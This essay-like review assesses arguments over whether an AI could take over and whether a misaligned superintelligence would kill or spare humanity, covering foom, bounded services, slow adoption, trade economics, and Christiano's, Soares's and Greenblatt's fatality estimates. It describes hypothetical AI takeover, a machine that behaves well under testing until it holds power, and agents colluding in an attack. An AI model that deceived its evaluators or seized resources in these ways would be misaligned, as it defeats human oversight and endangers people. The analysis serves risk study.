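Yudkowsky and Soares compare opposing such an AI to playing against the best chess program, where you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you, so they do not present this scenario as a prediction. But even the best program loses to a strong player if it starts with few enough pieces. An AI would begin with no army, land or factories, so the comparison works only if intelligence can make up for lacking them.

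### The company that improves its own tools

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one AI could get so far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

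The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had already tried something similar. In 1962 he saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. One team, or one AI, would struggle to produce them all.

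Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor leave the others behind, such as past wins making future wins easier or rivals being unable to learn from each other's work. He thought farming and industry produced less lopsided results than the origin of life did mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The computer mouse did not make Engelbart's team much more intelligent, but an AI that improved its own design would become better at making further improvements. He thought this was why human brains had put people so far ahead of other animals while Engelbart's tools had changed so little.

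Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's expectations have held up entirely. Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which people typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, but today's leading systems learned their general knowledge from data. They also needed enormous numbers of chips, which makes a sudden leap by a small, secret project less likely. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky had realised. Several companies have built models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected, but no AI has yet run its own development from start to finish, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's main claim.

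### Services instead of a single agent

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be one powerful machine. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded job such as translating a book or designing a bridge. The bridge-design service would have a budget and a deadline, and it would not need any long-term goal for the world. Developing new services could also be a service, so AI could speed up AI research, and people could have superhuman help with nearly everything, without creating a superintelligent agent that might turn against them.

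Critics answer that customers want agents that can do a whole job, because otherwise somebody has to connect the services and supervise them. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Drexler could reply that an agent with a fixed task and budget is still a bounded service, and that his plan never ruled out long jobs.

A harder problem for Drexler is that bounded systems might work together in ways nobody intended, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. He had recommended using systems with different training, knowledge and roles to make collusion harder, whereas most of those agents ran on the same model. The attack therefore shows that separate assignments are not enough to prevent collusion, but it provides little evidence about whether his more diverse systems would collude.

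### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, and find limits on speed at each stage. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on real roads to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would slow AI's impact even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

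They also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI gains much of its power when people connect it to bank accounts, machinery or weapons. They expect people to demand reliable work on small jobs first, so a machine that took an order for paperclips too literally would fail long before anybody gave it a large factory. They think controlling AI systems, for instance by auditing and monitoring them, will become a growing part of people's jobs.

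AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy AI tools, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A takeover might not need wide adoption. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

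A trial period also works only if a dangerous machine fails it. A misaligned machine that understood the test could behave well until it had real power. AI Futures Project therefore considers control useful while AI is near human level but inadequate against a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly propose giving each AI system access only to what it needs, so that even a misaligned system can't misuse the rest. But this depends on access controls that AI can't break. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though nobody was actively defending the network.

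### How much AI research AI already does

The best public evidence about the loop comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this overstates the productivity gain.

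Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 its model sped the code up threefold on average, and by April 2026 a newer model sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Claude was less impressive at choosing what to do next. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step at each one. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged these comparisons, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

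Speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI makes 57% of the work eight times faster, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Even if that 57% took no time at all, the job would go only 2.3 times as fast. An intelligence explosion would therefore require AI to speed up nearly everything, including the decisions and experiments that now slow researchers down.

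In September, Campbell reported Anthropic's newer measure of how much of its AI research and development AI was directing (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Narayanan pointed out that the highest level on Anthropic's automation scale was still at 0%. He argued that software companies had released products only moderately faster after AI began to write nearly all their code. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the parts of a job that nobody can specify as a task, and he considers this bottleneck essential for keeping control. But he accepts that a closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, could upset that balance, and he thinks it would be a good target for regulation.

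Anthropic was nevertheless developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a report by the news agency AP (2026) on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is strong evidence that AI development has sped up, but a doubling in a year is much slower than Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours. We also can't infer r from the doubling, because AI companies have been adding chips and staff as well as using better AI.

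Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Hanson lists this kind of secrecy among the things that make it easier for one competitor to pull ahead. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

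### How forecasts have fared

People who expected AI to progress slowly have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had been too cautious. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

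The boldest forecasts overestimated the speed of AI progress, but not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. Forecasters have also done well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

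This record is a good reason not to assume that AI will stay too weak to take over. It is much weaker evidence that a takeover would succeed, because a high score in mathematics does not give a machine land or soldiers. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment so far. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this if AI methods were improving quickly but spreading slowly through the economy.

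### The need for factories

None of these results shows that AI can run physical industry without people. If an AI killed everyone today, it would soon lose electricity because nobody would repair the power stations, and nobody would make new chips. In the story, Sable solves this problem by keeping people at work until it has enough robots.

Replacing human labour could take a long time. A million robots able to do any manual job would have to double in number about twelve times to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. That would take twelve years if they doubled every year, or one year if they doubled every month. Making robots also requires mines, motors and factories, any of which could slow the growth. AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in factories than in offices, though it doesn't consider them insurmountable. Anthropic likewise expects no immediate change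 in industrial production from self-improving AI alone, but thinks that capable robots might soon follow.

Fast thinking would shorten the design work but not every experiment. If a new alloy has to sit under load for a month, a machine that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person could do more than 800 years of human thinking during the test. It might use that time to plan a better experiment or find a way to do without one.

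Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do without ordinary factories by using molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, which shows that very small things can copy themselves quickly. But bacteria evolved through billions of years of trial and error. A superintelligence would have to design something comparable mostly by calculation, and nobody knows how much of the work would still need slow experiments. The lack of robots would offer little protection if a few weeks of experiments were enough, but if the work took years, people would have more chances to notice and intervene.

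### Many machines, or a slow handover

Hanson's scenario of many competitors would change the paperclip story more than the Dyson-sphere story. One machine could not turn the Earth into paperclips if others were competing for the same iron, so it might have to fight them or bargain for a share. The Dyson-sphere story involves several superintelligences and requires only that people no longer control them. If every powerful machine were misaligned, a balance of power among them would not by itself restore human control, and competition between them could also be deadly.

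Rivalry could protect people if some of the machines were on their side and strong enough to restrain the others. A machine might also report a rival's plot to people in order to win their favour, if they still had something to offer it. Neither is likely among a million copies of the same model, which would probably share whatever faults their training had produced.

Power could also pass to machines without a fight. A company might let an AI run its warehouses because it made fewer mistakes than people, and an army might let one direct its drones because people were too slow. Each decision could be sensible on its own but hard to reverse. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India with its own army. The British government was able to take over in 1858 because it was still stronger than the Company. If people had handed their armies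 and power stations to machines, there might be nobody strong enough to take back control.

A slow handover would be safer than Yudkowsky's foom in one way, because people would have years to find faults and retrain the machines. It would also prove him wrong about speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that the usual predictions about superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast it will get there. A handover that took fifty years could still end with machines in control. It would also remove the greatest obstacle to a takeover, since people would by then have built the robots and factories themselves and a misaligned machine that could wait would not need to seize them.

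## Why an indifferent machine would not leave the Earth alone

A machine with its own robots and factories would not have to stay on Earth. Almost all the matter and energy in the solar system is elsewhere, which is why many people expect a superintelligence to go there and leave the Earth to us. If they are right, the argument fails at its sixth premise even if the first five hold, because the machine could take what it wanted without killing anyone.

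### Machines that leave

In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), the physicist Frank Tipler points out that people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs would have the whole universe to expand into. He predicts that they will "leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most people's ancestors left East Africa. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, quoted in Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017), similarly says that AI will see "little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere". Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, accepts that people and AIs are competing for land but expects the competition to end once AIs find better sources of energy in space.

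Machines that left the Earth could still harm it. In a talk covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, Schmidhuber noted how little of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, and he did not expect the rest to keep escaping. Machines that went into space to capture it would be building a Dyson swarm, which could shade the Earth if they built it inside the Earth's orbit. The period of competition that Bardi describes would also be dangerous, because machines that start on the Earth have to make their first factories and rockets from what is here, and the waste heat from a fast-growing industry could make the planet unliveable before they moved out.

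### A small cost is still a cost

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (September 2024), Yudkowsky attributes this objection to effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He answers that the machine would take the Earth's sunlight even if it did not need it, as long as having it made the machine slightly better off.

The machine is choosing between a swarm with a gap for the Earth and a swarm without one. Leaving no gap adds only a tiny fraction to the energy collected, but that fraction is roughly 8,500 times as much as humanity uses today. Unless the machine's goals give it a reason to leave the gap, the swarm without one is better. The rest of the solar system is available under both plans, so its size makes no difference to the choice.

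Yudkowsky adds that a machine that did want people to live would not need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 W, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In his view, the argument that space is large enough for the machine to spare the Earth depends entirely on the assumption that it cares about people at least a little.

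### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky compares the machine to Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods magnate with a fortune of about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but he will not give it to a stranger.

Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. But he gives to causes he has chosen, which is close to Yudkowsky's point. Yudkowsky says he is claiming only that a powerful mind will not give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, not that Arnault has never done any good.

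Another reader pointed out that Arnault has to refuse most requests because he does not have the roughly $620 billion it would take to give $77 to each of eight billion people, whereas the machine would have to spare only one Earth. Somebody replied with a speech by an imaginary GPT-100, which explains that if it gave humans a planet, every earlier model would want one too. The speech is funny but not very convincing, since older models could presumably run on any powered computer, while people depend on this planet in particular.

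A better objection is that people would only be asking to keep what they already have, and a man who won't give a stranger $77 usually won't rob him of it either. But he holds back because he respects other people's rights, or because he fears the police or a bad reputation. A completely indifferent machine would not respect anyone's rights, and one that had already taken over would have little reason to fear the police. In the Dyson-sphere scenario, the machine would not have to act against people directly, because its collectors would block the Earth's sunlight unless it kept steering them out of the way. People would keep their sunlight only if the machine kept working for their benefit.

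Arnault is a poor example because he has ordinary human concerns that the machine in the argument lacks. The readers' objections show that a rich agent may be generous if it cares about others, which Yudkowsky does not deny.

### Paying for sunlight

Perhaps people could buy their sunlight from the machine. David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. They gain because of comparative advantage, which a party has in a product if it gives up less of another product to make it than its partner would.

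*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person and an AI both make hamburgers and cat videos. Each item takes a certain amount of energy:

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 J | 10,000 J |
| AI | 5 J | 20 J |

To make a video, the AI gives up four hamburgers and the person gives up only one. Suppose the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. Both are better off, because the person gets two hamburgers for the energy that one would have taken, and the AI spends 10 J on the hamburgers to get a video that would have taken it 20 J to make.

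However, the AI would be much better off still if it took the person's energy. With the 10,000 J that the person put into one video, it could make 500. Trading saves it 10 J, so a successful theft is worth a thousand times as much as the trade. If a failed theft costs the AI nothing except the trade, it should try whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. (The post puts the chance at one in fifty thousand, which does not follow from its figures.)

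More generally, the stronger party does better by trading only if

G + C > R

where G is its gain from trade, C is what it would cost to take the weaker party's resources, and R is what those resources are worth to it. Here G is 10 J and R is 10,000 J, so the AI will trade only if theft would cost it more than 9,990 J.

Strong countries often trade with weak ones because they would gain fairly little from a war and would lose a lot. Much of a weak country's wealth consists of its people and what they have built, which a war would damage, and voters in the strong country may object to starting one. Europeans who reached the Americas were often in the opposite position. As Yudkowsky notes, the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land, and the newcomers took the land.

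A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argues that attacking people could remain difficult and risky even for a superintelligence. People would fight back, laws might still protect them, and other AIs might refuse to deal with a machine known to attack others. Human bodies also contain nothing that the machine could not find in ordinary rock. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine with rivals of similar power would attack people for their atoms. The argument is weaker for sunlight, which is worth far more than those atoms, and for a machine with no rivals.

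### Why cars were bad for horses

The economist Tyler Cowen asked his readers why comparative advantage had not protected horses. A passage he quotes in Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) describes how engines, particularly tractors, reduced the need for draught horses, and how owners sold many of them for slaughter. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says, without giving a source, that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959.

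The post argues that Ricardo's theory never applied to horses. The theory assumes that each party owns itself and can refuse to trade, but a horse cannot turn down an offer and go live on its own pasture. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, he would still want to divide the work efficiently, but he could decide how much the Portuguese got to eat. A superintelligence that could seize people's land, or force them to work, would have no reason to offer them a fair price.

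Respect for ownership would help only people who owned enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not whether the pay will support them. An employer will not pay more for a job than it would cost to get it done another way. The AI in the example can make a hundred videos for 2,000 J, so it would pay a person at most that much to make them. The person needs a million joules for the same work, so somebody who owned no energy and had to outbid the AI for it could earn at most 0.2% of what the job required.

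Horses were in much the same position when farmers bought tractors. They could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the land needed to grow their hay.

Even free labour can be more trouble than it is worth. Another commenter compares hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. The machine would have to explain each job, check the results and wait for people, who think far more slowly than it would.

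### A machine that taxes people

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. He assumes the machine gives no weight to human welfare, and asks when it would still hold back. In one of his models, a machine with no rivals rules people who cannot punish it or escape. It wants zinc for its paperclips, and people produce zinc. If it takes everything they have, they will produce less in future, so it may prefer to tax them and leave them enough to keep producing.

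Let S be what the machine gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period by taxing. The discount factor δ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for a more patient machine. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the machine will tax people as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine that can last indefinitely to be patient, so he thinks it would behave more like a calculating dictator than a raider.

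This result depends on s being lower than T, which means that after robbing people, the machine has no use for their land that yields more than taxing them would. Suppose it could replace the farms and cities with robots and solar panels that yielded 200 in every later period. No value of δ would then make taxing worthwhile, and a patient machine would have even more reason to clear the land than an impatient one. Thompson replies that people might still be useful for simple work, since the machine could spend its own time on harder problems. But this is the comparative advantage argument again, and people would still be using land and sunlight that could support more productive machines.

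In Thompson's bleakest model, the machine gets only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing no more than they need to survive, which leaves little to steal. A patient machine then pays in advance for extra zinc, and an impatient one ignores people. This defence works for zinc because people can decide not to mine it. They cannot withhold sunlight, and being otherwise ignored would not help them if a machine built a swarm overhead to collect it.

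### Soares's three reasons

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023) gives three reasons why a machine indifferent to people would kill them. The first is that it would use the Sun's energy. Soares expects the Earth to freeze inside a Dyson sphere. Waste heat from the collectors might keep it warm, but crops would still fail in the dark.

His second reason is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning everything alive on a square metre of the Earth gives about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. A rough calculation supports him, at least for land. The world's living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and about half of dry living matter is carbon, so its dry mass is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg. Dry wood releases about 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns. At that rate, all living matter would yield

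1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg × 1.8 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2 × 10²² J

Nearly all of this is on land, where it averages about 130 million joules per square metre, equal to roughly eight days of average sunlight at ground level.

How useful the energy in living matter would be depends on the machine's other energy sources. It equals about thirty years of humanity's present energy use, so it would be a considerable fuel supply for a machine still confined to the Earth. But the same amount reaches the Earth as sunlight every 33 hours, and the Sun emits it in about 50 microseconds. People make up only about one ten-thousandth of living matter, so the Sun takes a few billionths of a second to emit as much energy as their bodies contain.

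Soares argues that the Sun's much greater energy supply would not give the machine a reason to spare the biosphere, because it could use both. Burning living matter is worthwhile if it yields more energy than collecting it takes. It clearly can, since people have gained energy by burning wood for as long as they have had fire. Soares adds that extra energy early on could help the machine's space probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

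He is right that the machine should consider what it would gain by adding the biosphere, not how small the biosphere is next to the Sun. But collecting energy takes machinery that could be used for something else. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, one square metre of solar collector in Mercury's orbit delivers 3,000 W. In about twelve hours, it would supply as much energy as burning everything combustible on an average square metre of land. A machine short of robots would do better to build collectors than to clear forests. It would have a reason to do both only once it had robots to spare, and by then the gain from clearing forests would be extremely small. The machine's need for sunlight is a much stronger reason to expect people to die.

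Soares's third reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks the machine could take people apart more easily than it could watch everyone on Earth forever or protect all its equipment from whatever they built next.

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from people almost completely using less than a trillionth of its resources. He finds it more plausible that a weak AI would kill people, for example during a struggle for control. But a weak AI might also depend on people to run its power stations. The third reason is therefore most convincing for a machine that no longer needs people but can still be threatened by them. A stronger machine would need few resources to guard against people, but it might still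 kill them if that took fewer, since an indifferent machine would have no reason to use even slightly more to keep them alive.

### What follows if the machine does not care

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the core of this argument into a theorem. He describes a "jungle" economy in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. If an AI is stronger than every person and would still gain from having more even if it already had all the resources there are, the only stable outcome is that the AI takes everything. Gans omits the proof because it is trivial. His model assumes that taking things requires no effort or resources and that weaker agents cannot join forces.

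Gans then questions whether a paperclip machine would become that strong. He supposes that it could gain power only by creating another AI that specialised in gaining power. The second AI would keep everything for itself, so the paperclip machine would have the same problem with it that people have with the paperclip machine, and would decide not to switch it on. The machine would not have this reason to hold back if it could improve itself directly, or build a specialist whose goal is also to make paperclips.

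Theft is rarely free, so the condition for trade gives a more realistic version of the result. With one more term, V, for the value that the machine's goals place on people's survival, the machine will spare people only if

V + G + C > R

A superintelligence will take what people need to live if it does not care about them, can use more resources, and values those resources more than the trouble of taking them plus the benefits of dealing with people. These conditions do not depend on the size of the solar system, so the objection that space holds plenty of other resources fails against a completely indifferent machine.

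But the size of space does affect how indifferent a machine must be for the argument to work. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase a machine's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. If he is right, a very slight concern for people could outweigh that gain. Soares limits his post to an AI that does not care about people at all, and he acknowledges in the comments that this assumption needs a separate argument.

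## Whether a misaligned machine might still keep people alive

In a 2023 comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that a machine would gain so little by killing everyone that even a faint wish to keep people alive might stop it. He thought an AI takeover was about 50% likely to kill billions of people, but he complained that Soares's reasons did not show why the figure should be 50% rather than 1%. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, replied that he agreed with nearly all of the comment.

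Christiano estimated that keeping people alive would take a billionth to a trillionth of the machine's future resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is only about $100, and people would spend far more to protect the environment, help aliens, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected advanced AI systems to have messy preferences too, with many chances for one of them to favour the civilisation that built them. He thought a 50% chance that such a machine would care about people a little was plausible, but that 10% was too low.

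If killing people or sparing them makes almost no difference to the machine's other goals, a slight preference for people to be dead would decide the outcome as easily as a slight preference for keeping them alive.

Shulman also answered Soares's worry that surviving people might build a rival superintelligence. He wrote that the machine could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that the guards would not need much more energy than the people's bodies do.

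### Likelier causes of mass death

Christiano thought a machine might kill everyone out of complete indifference, but he considered three other causes of mass death more likely.

Christiano put conflict between powerful AI systems first. AI systems lose almost nothing if they all expand into space a few days later, but one that delays while its rivals do not may lose a war. If two rivals each double their industry every week, a three-day lead makes one about 35% larger than the other at any given moment. Neither could then easily risk slowing down to keep the Earth from overheating, even if both would have liked to. He thought such damage from rapid industrial growth was both more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere.

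His second cause was a weak AI that killed people while taking over, for example by carrying out a threat or because it had no other way to stop them from fighting back. The third was an AI that wanted something besides resources. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or dislike people.

Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the main cause of death that Christiano foresaw mostly disappears, and people's survival depends on that AI's goals. If Hanson is right that many competitors will keep pace with one another, war between them is a larger part of the danger.

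### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to quantify these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. The figures are his judgements, and he called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
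|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover assume that industry has not already killed everyone. The extinction risks add up to 24%, which he rounded to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, so the average toll is

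0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt thought that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, pause while they moved everyone inside, and then carry on. Preserving the Earth itself would delay them longer, though probably still by less than a year. Scanning people's brains and running the scans as software would use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the machines had.

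Because keeping people alive would take so few resources, he judged it 85% likely that the machines would have at least a slight motive to do it. He then allowed a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the machines were impatient, in a race, or never got round to such a tiny priority. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that the machines have a slight motive and that it saves most people. He raised this to about 75% because some machines might care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly.

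The 85% estimate matters most, and it covers two different motives. The machines might themselves care about people, or someone else might reward them for sparing people. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the first at about 35% and the second at about 75%, but the second figure assumes that the machines take such rewards seriously and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original figure. But he accepted that they are linked, and the conditions on the second could easily fail. Without outside rewards, the chance that slight concern exists and is enough to keep people alive falls from about 70% to 28%. His optimism about industrial expansion therefore depends mainly on the rewards, the strangest part of the argument.

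Deaths during the takeover are just as hard to estimate. Greenblatt noted that human coups usually kill a small share of the population, and that an AI that gained power gradually might gain nothing from a massacre. Readers objected that people who stage a coup want a country to rule and fear sanctions if they slaughter its inhabitants, while an AI with its own robots would have neither reason to hold back. One reader suggested that such an AI might start a nuclear war and rebuild with the surviving machines. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

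His estimates have also changed. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, but soon lowered it to about a third and later to 20%. After publishing the 2025 notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25% to about 35%. These changes came from further reflection rather than new data, so the estimates are best read as one careful person's uncertainty.

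### A small share or a small preference

A billionth of the reachable universe is still enormous. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is one five-billionth of the total, which implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. A month's delay would therefore lose a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars if a typical galaxy has 100 billion.

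Whether slight concern can outweigh 25 billion stars depends on how the machine compares them with people. Suppose that its utility is

U = G + v

where G is the number of galaxies it fills, and v is a bonus it receives only if people survive. It will accept a month's delay only if v is greater than 0.25, so it must value humanity more than 25 billion stars. Now suppose that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before, so that

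U = ln G + v

The same delay now lowers the machine's utility by 0.25 divided by 15 billion, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, while doubling its territory would raise it by 0.69. This machine would spare people even if it valued them only one 40-billionth as much as doubling its territory.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes made the same point with fruit. If he valued a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, he would buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of his budget on apples. On this view, a machine that slightly prefers a world with people in it will still choose the extra galaxy every time, unless it values variety or gains less from each additional galaxy.

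Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to spend a billionth of one's resources on people, however much that billionth could buy. He conceded that a machine that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no such willingness. But he pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, because they respect the people already there. Another reader thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share this human insensitivity to scale.

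Both kinds of concern are coherent, so the disagreement is about which kind training would produce. The paperclip maximiser has the first kind at best, since it values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first. Christiano's argument offers little hope with a machine like that. It is stronger for a machine with many competing wants, some of which it can nearly satisfy. But such a machine might also have many other minor goals, and keeping people alive would have to be among those it chose to spend resources on.

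Large absolute numbers can mislead in the other direction. One reader, allowing eight tonnes of matter per person, calculated that the matter needed to support one person for one second could instead do as much computing as all today's computers would in three billion years. Eight billion people would need 6.4 × 10¹³ kg, about one part in 30 million billion of the solar system's mass. Both figures describe the same choice, but the first makes the resources needed to keep people alive look enormous and the second makes them look negligible.

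### Kept alive but changed

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine that cared about people might still change them. They compare it to conservationists, who want to preserve nature but might, if they could, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. A machine could likewise preserve humanity but remove whatever it disliked about people.

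A wish for "free people getting what they want" could also go wrong in many ways. The machine might grant every request, including the first request to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of caring badly, not as predictions. They conclude that a machine has to care in exactly the right way, which they consider nearly as hard to achieve as full alignment.

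Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound more difficult than it is. If people tried to help weaker creatures and the creatures clearly hated the help, most people would try something else. They would not need a complete theory of what the creatures ought to want. A machine could avoid most of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples by asking people first and leaving them alone if they said no. Christiano partly persuaded Soares, who moved somewhat during their exchange towards expecting that a misaligned machine would keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

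Some of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Greenblatt counts someone as dead if the machine rewires them into a very different person without their informed consent. He also counts people whose bodies it replaces with running copies of their brains, called uploads, unless they would accept this on reflection. His 50% therefore includes some people whose minds would still be running. Another participant thought a machine would prefer uploads because it could store them with few resources and decide later what to do with them. Someone whose upload is never run is no better off than if they had died, and many religious people might prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded at all.

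Some outcomes could be worse than death. A machine might hurt people to pressure someone who cares about them, or training might leave it with a cruel desire about people in particular. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely. But they become relevant if the machine is assumed to take an interest in people, because that interest might not be kind.

### Rewards for mercy from elsewhere

People probably could not save themselves by making a deal with the machine because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Several writers have therefore looked for somebody more powerful who might reward it for sparing people.

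A misaligned machine might keep people alive in order to trade them, and aliens are the simplest candidates for a buyer. As it spread through space, the machine might eventually meet a civilisation that would trade for living humans, or for stored copies of their brains. Soares finds this plausible, but not very comforting.

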